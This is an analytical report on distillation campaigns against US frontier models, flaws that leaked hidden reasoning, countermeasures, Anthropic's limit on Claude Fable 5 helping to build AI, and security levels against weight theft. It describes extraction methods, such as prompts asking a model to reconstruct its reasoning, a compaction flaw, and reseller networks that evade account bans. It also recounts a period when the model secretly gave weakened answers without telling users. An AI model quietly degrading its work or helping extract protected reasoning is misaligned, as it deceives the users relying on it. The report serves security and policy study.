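Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model has to find out why a training run keeps failing, its final answer may be a single corrected line of code, but its reasoning may run to several pages, covering the possible causes it considered, the tests it ran, and the wrong turns it took before finding the bug. A student model trained on that reasoning can learn how to search for a correction as well as what one looks like. This search is most of the work in debugging, which OpenAI treats as an early sign of research ability.

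In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, student models that learned from a model's exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries of it, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a post on a personal blog (O'Shei, 2026).

Many US developers therefore hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, and distillers have tried to get around this. In one campaign that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, the prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The resulting reconstruction is plausible but may leave out the wrong turns, which are some of the most useful parts.

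### The advisory of September 2026

The most serious accusations are in a joint cybersecurity advisory that the three agencies published on 8 September 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, in millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Z.AI alone had taken billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. For the other five, the agencies give some of the skills and models involved:

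| Company | Period | Skills it was after | Model or models it improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Reasoning, writing, work as an agent | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service, images | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning, software engineering | M2 |
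| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding, work as an agent | Step 4 |

The companies reached the models through the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers. Some resellers, known as "transfer stations", hide where requests come from. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one.

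The agencies say the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed or supported them. The difference may not matter much for misuse, because a government can use a company's model without having ordered the copying. CNAS reports that China's security services have already adopted models from DeepSeek and others.

Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of American models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 had been public since January 2025. The agencies may mean the later versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released, but then the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download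 and use. The developers' own records support the main accusation, but these slips are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied what.

The agencies also conclude from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. That doesn't follow, because a company might also send millions of prompts if the answers were cheap and helped a little.

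### What the developers had already reported

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In June it wrote to two US senators about Alibaba (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*), and in September it published higher figures for Alibaba (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

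| Company accused | Reported in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the first three companies together |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Included in the 24,000 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July | September | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 |

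The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the figures cannot be added. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi, according to the American radio station WDEZ.

Anthropic gave fairly specific grounds for the February accusations. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to publicise such cases, since it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. But other developers have made similar claims. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned US lawmakers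 in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. CNAS cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the exchanges in the February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of R1, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good solutions. Even after dividing Lambert's total among three companies, CNAS puts the difference at "orders of magnitude".

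That overstates it, because an equal share would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 dataset, and the shares were far from equal. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for most of the rest. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it collected roughly 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset.

### Flaws that exposed hidden reasoning

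In July 2026, OpenAI found people extracting its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 before OpenAI stopped the operation on 28 July. The users had found a way to get a model to repeat its protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

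OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity. It published no technical evidence and was unsure whether all the activity was connected, so its accusation is harder to assess than Anthropic's.

In August, Xint, a company that uses AI to find security flaws, discovered a way to extract the reasoning that the repairs had not covered, through the feature that condenses long conversations. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reports that Xint recovered raw reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint a $6,000 reward. Xint argued that the flaw would have allowed large-scale distillation, but it did not report training a student model on the recovered reasoning.

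*Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) also suggests that stolen reasoning could make distillation cheaper. A distiller with the real reasoning does not have to pay a model to reconstruct it, or use as much computing time letting the student find good methods by trial and error. Earlier in October, *GhostCompact* (Becker, 2026) described a separate fault that Xint had found in OpenAI's billing, which could make OpenAI's leading models almost free to use.

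The importance of such savings depends on who is collecting the data. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, 283,000 records of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $57,000, which is significant for a small group but not for a large company. At the same price, 400 billion tokens would cost $8 million, so free access would be a useful saving even for a large company.

Shortening the reasoning in the records can also lower the cost of training on them. Griot and colleagues had other models do this before training, which reduced the number of training tokens to between 12% and 30% of the original.

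### Does research ability carry over?

A student model can pick up its teacher's tone, layout and confidence without matching its accuracy. It can also do well on a benchmark because its training prompts resembled the questions. To show that a skill has carried over, evaluators have to test the student on tasks that differ from those it trained on, and compare it with the same model before distillation.

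CNAS cites limited measurements by Epoch AI in which distillation meaningfully improved a model's performance on specific benchmarks. In the experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, answers from a safeguarded model gave open models dangerous chemistry abilities they had lacked.

The most relevant evidence on research comes from Gao and colleagues' RSI-Dojo. It was itself a kind of distillation, because the Qwen model learned from 324 of the frontier models' successful sessions. Some of the Qwen model's gain on PostTrainBench may have come from avoiding simple mistakes, such as submitting a model in the wrong format. But it also had to choose data, run the training and fix what went wrong, and it became much better at the whole job, so it learned useful research engineering from only a few hundred examples.

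Other parts of research are harder to copy this way. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, so records of their work contain few examples of it. Bad examples are also harder to filter out, because a program can test corrected code in seconds, but it may take months to discover whether a research direction was a good choice. The distiller would have to train the student model on good and bad decisions alike, or find an expert to sort them.

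Long tasks are a further difficulty. CNAS expects that using an American model to grade a student model's work has a very different effect on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve than on problems that take 10 million. Chan and colleagues estimate that a research task that takes a person one day requires about 500,000 tokens. At that rate, a month-long project would require close to 10 million. An early mistake in such a project can also put the student in a situation that none of the teacher's records cover.

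The Chinese campaigns seem to have concentrated on engineering. Anthropic's February report lists coding, tool use and reasoning among the main targets. The NSA, CISA and FBI also list supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the "capabilities" that Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax extracted. This could mean that the companies asked American models how to train better ones, which would be close to copying AI research, or only that they used the models' answers in those stages of training.

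A company may not need to copy an AI research assistant if it can use the original. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development. Someone with a disguised account can have the original model do research engineering, unless the developer restricts requests for help with building AI, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. A copy has the advantage of working even after the developer closes the account.

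### How much Chinese progress has other causes?

Nobody outside the Chinese companies can measure how much distillation contributed to their models. CNAS points out that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outside analysts have neither the starting model nor the data.

CNAS still thinks the contribution is large. It argues that Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run such elaborate campaigns for nothing, and notes that China has fewer companies that produce expert training data. It also cites Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". These are good reasons to think that distillation is worth its cost, but if a large campaign costs only a few million dollars, even a modest improvement would justify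 it.

Comparing the finished models doesn't settle the matter either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. This could be because programming is easier to distil, or because Chinese companies put more of their effort into programming since customers pay for it.

CNAS also argues that distillation saves Chinese companies scarce compute, since American machines generate the data. This saving looks fairly small. At the 10^13 tokens a day that Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, producing 400 billion tokens would take about an hour. A company with a hundredth of OpenAI's compute could do it in four days. But it could not produce answers as good as those of a model it does not have, and those answers are probably the main thing distillation provides.

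China also has skilled researchers and plenty of electricity and data, and its companies get additional chips through smuggling, domestic production and remote access to foreign data centres. If American developers blocked all distillation of their models, Chinese progress would probably slow but not stop. The skills already copied would keep spreading, because other companies can freely distil the Chinese models that have them.

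### The gap between open and closed models

The gap between closed and open-weight models is often measured as the time from when a closed model first reaches some level of performance to when an open-weight model matches it. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of four months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year. The difference between SWE-Bench Verified and ARC-AGI suggests that the gap varies with the test. On Gao and colleagues' version of PostTrainBench, two Chinese open-weight models had already overtaken GPT-5.5, though not necessarily the newest American models.

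Theft is less attractive when anyone can soon download a similar model, especially if the target has already been released. A criminal syndicate might spend several months stealing a newly released model, when anyone could download something similar about four months after the release. If it stole an internal model a hypothetical five months before release, it would have the model about nine months before a similar one could be downloaded.

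If AI research speeds up, though, the same gap in time becomes a larger gap in ability. At three times today's pace, four months would bring as much progress as a year does now, so a thief would gain much more by closing a four-month gap than one would today.

For small groups, a short gap matters more as a source of free models, which they can download unnoticed without breaking in or opening false accounts. They can also remove any refusals, so it makes little difference whether the student model inherited the teacher's safeguards.

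In the first section's invented example, a small group had a 0.1 chance of getting a research system. If an equally good system is free to download, that chance becomes 1, and the product of the group's three chances rises tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05. For a capable state, the product rises only from 0.063 to 0.09. After including the 0.8 chance that a capable system exists, the average for the two rises from 2.7% to 5.6%, with most of the increase coming from the small group. The group's main obstacle is then its shortage of chips and skilled people.

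The gap also gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model is good at finding software flaws, its developer and others have about four months to fix as many as they can before an open model can find them. A theft could take away that time without the defenders knowing.

### How well the countermeasures work

Account checks make distillation more expensive but rarely stop it. Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had often exploited. But it also found one reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The network replaced each account that Anthropic closed and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

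Detection works best against large campaigns. CNAS lists four kinds of evidence: what the prompts ask for, who owns the account, where the requests come from, and how usage changes over time. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. In OpenAI's July case, users averaged four prompts each over two days, so few would have stood out individually, and OpenAI had to recognise that thousands were following the same pattern.

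Developers also see only part of the traffic to their models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it offers. If a distiller spreads requests across several services, each company sees only some of them.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could harm honest customers. As a made-up example, suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to distillers. If its detector flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 0.1% of all others, it would flag 9,000 distillers' accounts and almost 10,000 honest customers' accounts. Those customers would get worse answers without knowing why.

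OpenAI has become better at hiding its models' reasoning. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, collecting 324 records would take about 162,000 attempts, which OpenAI would have a good chance of noticing. But tests cover only the methods the testers know about, and Xint found its flaw after OpenAI had repaired a similar one.

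O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to see when an agent is going wrong. The objection has some force, because a customer who cannot read an agent's reasoning may notice a mistake only after the agent has deleted something. Developers can monitor the hidden reasoning themselves, but they know less than the customer about what the agent was supposed to do.

Sharing warnings helps because each company sees only part of the distillation activity. Anthropic passes technical details to other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared what it learned in July with the Frontier Model Forum, and said that other companies' models had the same weakness. Warnings help most when they let other companies fix a flaw before distillers try to exploit it.

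Governments have so far done less to deter the companies. In April 2026, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026) and promised to help developers respond. Uren (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026) doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories. The much larger figures for Alibaba in the following months suggest that it did not.

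A developer could prevent ordinary distillation by keeping an automated researcher for its own use, since outsiders could not send it prompts. The developer's employees would still produce records of the researcher's work, and these are much smaller than the weights. At about 4 bytes per token, records of 324 sessions of 500,000 tokens each would take up around 650 megabytes, or about one three-thousandth the size of a 2-terabyte model. A limit on outgoing data that protects the weights might not stop an employee from taking the records.

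## Claude Fable 5's limits on helping to build AI

A company that can buy access to an AI model does not need to steal or copy it to get help with research. In June 2026, Anthropic limited this help by making Claude Fable 5, its best public model at the time, less useful for building frontier language models, meaning the most capable ones. At first, Anthropic did not tell customers when the limit affected them. After an outcry, it ended the secrecy within about two days, but it has kept the limit.

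### Which requests Anthropic limited

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 initially went to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording of the limit from the models' system card. Anthropic gave three examples of the work it had in mind:

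- pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares huge amounts of text and trains a new model on it
- distributed training infrastructure, which divides the training among many chips
- the design of accelerators, chips specialised for AI

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the limit would have applied to roughly 30% of their requests. AI developers probably use the model far more than average, so the true share was presumably lower, but a company training large models would still have run into the limit regularly.

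### How the hidden version worked

Anthropic named three methods for making the model less effective. It could change the text of a request before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights that alter what the model does. In all three cases, Fable 5 itself still answered. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

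Weakening one ability without disturbing the rest was difficult. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and that the model showed apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase signs of distress.

### What Anthropic told users

Early accounts disagree about whether Anthropic told users about the limit on AI development, partly because it described its safeguards in two places. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a safeguard for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation passed their request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. It did not mention the limit on AI development in that announcement. It disclosed the limit in the 319-page system card, where it also said that users would not see it operate. Customers could therefore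 find out that the limit existed, but not whether it had affected a particular answer.

Anthropic announced the change on 10 June and revised the system card the next day. Accounts that describe a notice for requests about AI development are correct for the revised version.

| Period | What happened to a flagged request | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, 9 June | Fable 5 answered with reduced ability | No notice |
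| After the change in June | Opus 4.8 answered in Anthropic's apps; for developers using the API, the request was blocked unless they had set up a fallback | A notice naming the model, or a reason for the refusal |
| By November | The same, except that the newer Opus 5 answered | The same |

The API is the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Anthropic also suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, but for a different reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had imposed export controls after learning of a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations in late June, with government approval, and Fable 5 to the public on 1 July.

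### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that recent models can speed up their own development. It was worried about the overall pace of AI progress, and particularly about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe these risks were.

Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. But the terms mostly restrain companies that intend to follow them, so relying on them alone would give dishonest companies help that honest ones went without. Anthropic therefore argued that technical enforcement avoids speeding up the developers most willing to break the rules. It had some reason to expect violations, since it had already accused several Chinese companies of using false accounts to distil Claude.

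Anthropic's rules did not require the limit. In the same system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not doubled the pace of the company's progress, so the model fell short of the threshold for automated research. The limit is compatible with that judgement because a model can save a rival weeks of work on training software long before it can run a research programme.

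Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limit, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to cover more ground, which takes longer to develop and catches more innocent requests. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly with few false alarms, and thought it could aim a hidden limit more narrowly. It called the decision to hide the limit "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

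### Hidden degradation and trust

Many critics objected more to the secrecy than to the limit. Fortune (2026) reported that they expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. Dean W. Ball, an AI researcher and policy analyst quoted in DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken the model's work on machine learning without telling the user.

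Secrecy also caused practical problems. An engineer who gets a poor answer about how to divide a training run among 1,000 chips cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic weakened it, and may waste days of computing on the advice. People whose requests were never flagged would have the same doubt, so trust could suffer far beyond 0.03% of traffic. A hidden limit could also distort outside tests of how well a model does AI research, because a low score might reflect the limit rather than the model's ability.

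Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best available model in his own field. He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier (a separate AI system that flags certain requests) and passed flagged requests to a weaker model, as it did for biology. Anthropic soon made that change, and Lambert praised its speed but thought it had not fully restored trust.

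### Harm to outside research

Lambert's other concern remains after the change. He argues that AI is safer when people outside a few leading companies can study and build it, and that Anthropic's limit makes this harder.

The limit hinders some kinds of research more than others. A university group that fine-tunes a small model to study deception does not need a new pretraining pipeline, so the limit should rarely affect it. A nonprofit that trains a large open model from scratch needs nearly everything on Anthropic's list. Such groups also tend to have fewer engineers than the leading companies, so they would benefit more from the help.

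Anthropic replies that its classifiers target a narrow set of tasks and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. It also gives affected users an answer from a model that is still very capable. However, Anthropic acknowledges in its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the limit.

Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he suggested that the company with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access. He argued that the frontier would then not advance, "by definition". That doesn't follow, because the other companies could use the model to build a better one. But he is right that Anthropic's limit slows its rivals but not its own research.

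### Safety or self-interest

*Behold Mythos!* objects to the limit even when users can see it, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own. Lambert called the original policy a tactic to entrench Anthropic's market position, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

Anthropic's own wording gives the critics some support. In the system card, it headed part of its discussion "competitive use safeguards." In its developer guide, it now explains these refusals by saying that the request could help with competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. That explanation does not mention the danger of faster AI progress.

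However, Anthropic had published its safety concern in a risk report in February, four months before it released Fable 5. The comparison with Windows also leaves out the reason for that concern, which is that an AI model, unlike a word processor, could help design a more dangerous successor. A company can have both safety and commercial motives, and this rule serves both.

Anthropic's treatment of vetted users is partial evidence of why it limits help with AI development. At launch, its security partners could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers. It has since opened application programmes in both fields. The help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* directs users to these programmes but lists none for AI development. If Anthropic only wanted to keep help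 from careless developers, it could let careful ones apply. The lack of such a programme therefore fits the commercial explanation better. However, it also fits a wish to slow AI development in general, and Anthropic would find it awkward to judge which of its competitors are careful.

### Changes in later versions

Anthropic says little about the limit in its main descriptions of the later models. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, describes safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, as does Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November. Someone who read only these passages might conclude that Anthropic had lifted the limit.

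The restriction still applies to all three versions, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The article's examples include distributed training and accelerator design, as before, and also writing kernels (low-level chip programs) for "certain non-standard chips". Anthropic does not name the chips, but the kernel restriction would matter most to developers who cannot get standard chips, such as Chinese companies subject to US export controls.

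Anthropic has also extended the limit to Opus 5.5, which is outside the Fable series. Flagged requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5, which has no such limit, so a blocked customer can still get help from a recent Anthropic model.

Since September or earlier, Anthropic has charged for requests that it blocks under this limit, even if the model has not yet written anything. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge is small for a company with a large budget. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, 100,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $800. Closing the accounts that send them would probably deter such attempts more.

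OpenAI's published rules don't call for a similar limit, even for models that OpenAI rates High for AI self-improvement, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers of open-weight models could not enforce such a limit, because users run those models on their own machines.

### What the limit cannot prevent

A rival that Anthropic turns away can therefore use another company's model, or Opus 5. It loses only the difference in ability between Fable and the best alternative, which shrinks as other models catch up. A rival could also try to split a large project into pieces that look like ordinary programming. Anthropic's classifiers make this harder by checking everything the model reads, including files and search results, but many parts of a training system resemble other large software projects.

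The limit would be even less effective against someone who wants a specialised harmful system. In experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Rank and colleagues, agents adapted small models using a single chip. None of Anthropic's examples covers such work, because the limit is about building frontier models. If a customer tried to train a small hacking model with Fable's help, Anthropic would have to rely on its cybersecurity classifiers to detect the purpose. Widening the limit to all fine-tuning might stop some of these projects, but it would also block much academic and safety research.

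These limits would not restrain someone who stole the weights, because the thief could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers. The hidden version of the limits would not have restrained a thief either, because Anthropic applied those changes while the model was running. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. The same theft would also give the state the model's full ability to help build AI.

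Stricter limits could make theft more attractive. A rival that can buy nearly the same help has little reason to risk theft. But if developers keep their best research systems to themselves and nobody sells an equally good model, stealing the weights may become the quickest way to get one.

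## Google DeepMind's security rules for models that do AI research

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the clearest explanation by any leading developer of how a stolen automated AI researcher could lead to other dangers. In this voluntary framework, the company recommends stronger security for models that can do AI research than for models that can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but it does not promise to reach the levels it recommends. Anthropic has taken a similar position, and OpenAI has not said how capable an attacker its security should stop.

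### Levels of ability and levels of security

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. For each one, it recommends a security level based on RAND's scale. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, has five:

| What the model can do | Recommended security | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | Theft could be very damaging, but these people are unlikely to manage it |
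| Add severe harm through high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want the model, but defenders can automate and adapt |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically where the stakes are high | SL2+ | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
| Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 | A thief could use it to build stronger models with other dangerous abilities |
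| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | SL4 | A thief with enough compute could soon go far beyond all the other levels |

SL2+, Google DeepMind's own addition to the scale, is SL2 with extra precautions against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. These precautions include background checks, a team for insider threats, and staff who look for intruders day and night. Earlier versions of the framework recommended only SL2 for these abilities, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. RAND designed SL3 to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 to also stop leading state-backed groups in their standard operations.

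A model reaches the SL3 threshold only after Google has used it to speed up AI development. This is easier to verify than a forecast, but the evidence may come too late to protect the weights. If Google started using a new model in January and confirmed in June that progress had become much faster, someone who stole the weights in March would have taken a model that needed SL3 but was protected at a lower level. To avoid this, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that should warn it before a model reaches a critical capability level, and it may strengthen security early.

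Google DeepMind's SL4 threshold has a stricter cost condition than Anthropic's threshold for replacing its researchers, which allows a system to cost up to five times as much as the researchers. A system that did all the research at three times the cost of human staff would count as full automation for Anthropic, but probably not for Google DeepMind. A state that wanted to catch up quickly might be willing to pay that much, so the condition could leave a very dangerous model at SL3.

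### From AI research to the other dangers

Someone who steals an automated researcher can try to build a model for any purpose, while a stolen biology model helps with biology. Google DeepMind argues that unrestricted access to a model at the SL3 threshold could help a thief reach "yet more powerful models and other critical capabilities". At the SL4 threshold, a thief with enough compute could do this quickly, perhaps before anyone had an effective defence. The company adds that a thief might run the model without adequate oversight.

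The argument is hard to dispute if AI research is fully automated. A system that can do the work of any team improving AI can also do the work of a team that makes a model better at hacking. Someone who stole the system would still need the chips, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, and a weapons project would also need laboratories and materials.

The argument is weaker at the SL3 threshold. A model could substantially accelerate Google's progress because thousands of experienced people use it well, and a thief without such people might gain much less. In Rank and colleagues' experiments, agents working alone could train a small model to do one narrow task but improved its advanced mathematics only a little. That evidence is from March 2026, and newer agents are better. Still, a model that makes good researchers faster does not necessarily let anyone else develop every other dangerous ability.

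### Choosing which thieves to stop

For biological and similar weapons, Google DeepMind bases its recommendation on who would gain most from the model. It expects this to be people with low to medium resources, who are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as a criminal syndicate, so SL2+ seems sufficient to the company.

This reasoning assumes that whoever steals the model also uses it. A skilled gang could steal a model and sell it to people who could not have stolen it themselves. AI that finds software flaws also makes a small group's budget a less reliable guide to what the group can steal.

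The same reasoning, applied to AI research, would call for more security than Google DeepMind recommends. Those who would gain most from a research model have large data centres and good researchers of their own. They are mostly rival companies and states, and RAND did not design SL3 to stop states. A state might even make stealing a fully automated researcher a top priority, and only SL5 is meant for that case. The SL5 Task Force has such a system in mind when it argues that developers should prepare for SL5.

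### Workflows and the cost of security

Google DeepMind has two reasons for stopping at SL3 when a model accelerates research but does not automate it. It expects the acceleration to come from models built into workflows, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. It also thinks this lower value does not justify security that would substantially slow innovation.

The PostTrainBench results with different agent software showed that some models depend on their workflow more than others. A good research model could also help the thief rebuild the missing workflow. Google DeepMind does not repeat the point about workflows for full automation, which makes sense because a fully automated system could probably do most of the rebuilding itself.

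If most of the value is in the workflow, that is a reason to protect the workflow as well as the weights. The framework's security levels are meant to prevent the theft or alteration of weights. An employee could copy the code and instructions that coordinate thousands of AI agents, much as Linwei Ding took design documents from Google. A thief with both the workflow and the weights would have nearly everything except the chips.

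Google DeepMind gives no estimate of what SL3 or SL4 would cost, though cost is a fair concern. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of a related measure, OpenAI's new monitoring, at about 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models. That monitoring is mainly for catching models that misbehave, so the figure is at best a rough indication of what stronger protection against theft might cost.

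Some of these burdens may ease as automation advances. Isolation slows down people who need to exchange files and work with colleagues elsewhere. If AI agents do most of the research inside the isolated network, its restrictions affect fewer people. SL4 could then become less burdensome at about the time Google DeepMind thinks it is needed.

### Does security work if only one company has it?

Google DeepMind says that its recommended security levels will be effective only if all frontier developers adopt them, and that the field as a whole must adopt SL4.

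This is right if developers have equally good research models and a state attacks whichever developer is easiest to steal from. Suppose there are five such developers, and the state has a 60% chance of stealing from one with ordinary security and a 15% chance of stealing from one with SL4 (invented figures). If four of them adopt SL4, the state's chance of getting such a model is still 60%. It drops to 15% only when the fifth adopts SL4 too.

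If only one developer has such a model, however, that developer can reduce the chance from 60% to 15% without anyone's cooperation. The first company to automate its research would be in this position, at least for a few months. The need for common standards is therefore a poor excuse for weak security at that company, although its security will reduce the chance by less once others catch up.

Developers have some basis for common standards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published safety policies. But a developer can publish a policy without reaching SL3, let alone SL4.

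Google DeepMind may also accept less security than it recommends. It may continue developing or deploying a model if it judges the security "adequate", for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. It may also do so if it thinks the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. If every developer made this comparison with the others, they could all remain at SL2 and call that adequate. A company whose model had no equal could not make the comparison, but it could still find another reason to call its security adequate.

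### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. Since version 3.0, published in February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has recommended roughly SL4 across the industry for models that can automate research, without committing Anthropic to reach that level on its own.

Anthropic says the protections it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action, and cites as an example RAND's conclusion that SL5 was out of reach. Anthropic could have made its higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. It also found that tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

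The original policy was meant to require important safeguards for training and launching new models. Under the new one, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and address any gaps between its own security and its recommendations for the industry. It has also published goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. These include pursuing "moonshot" research into unprecedented information security, and keeping central records of AI development that AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems.

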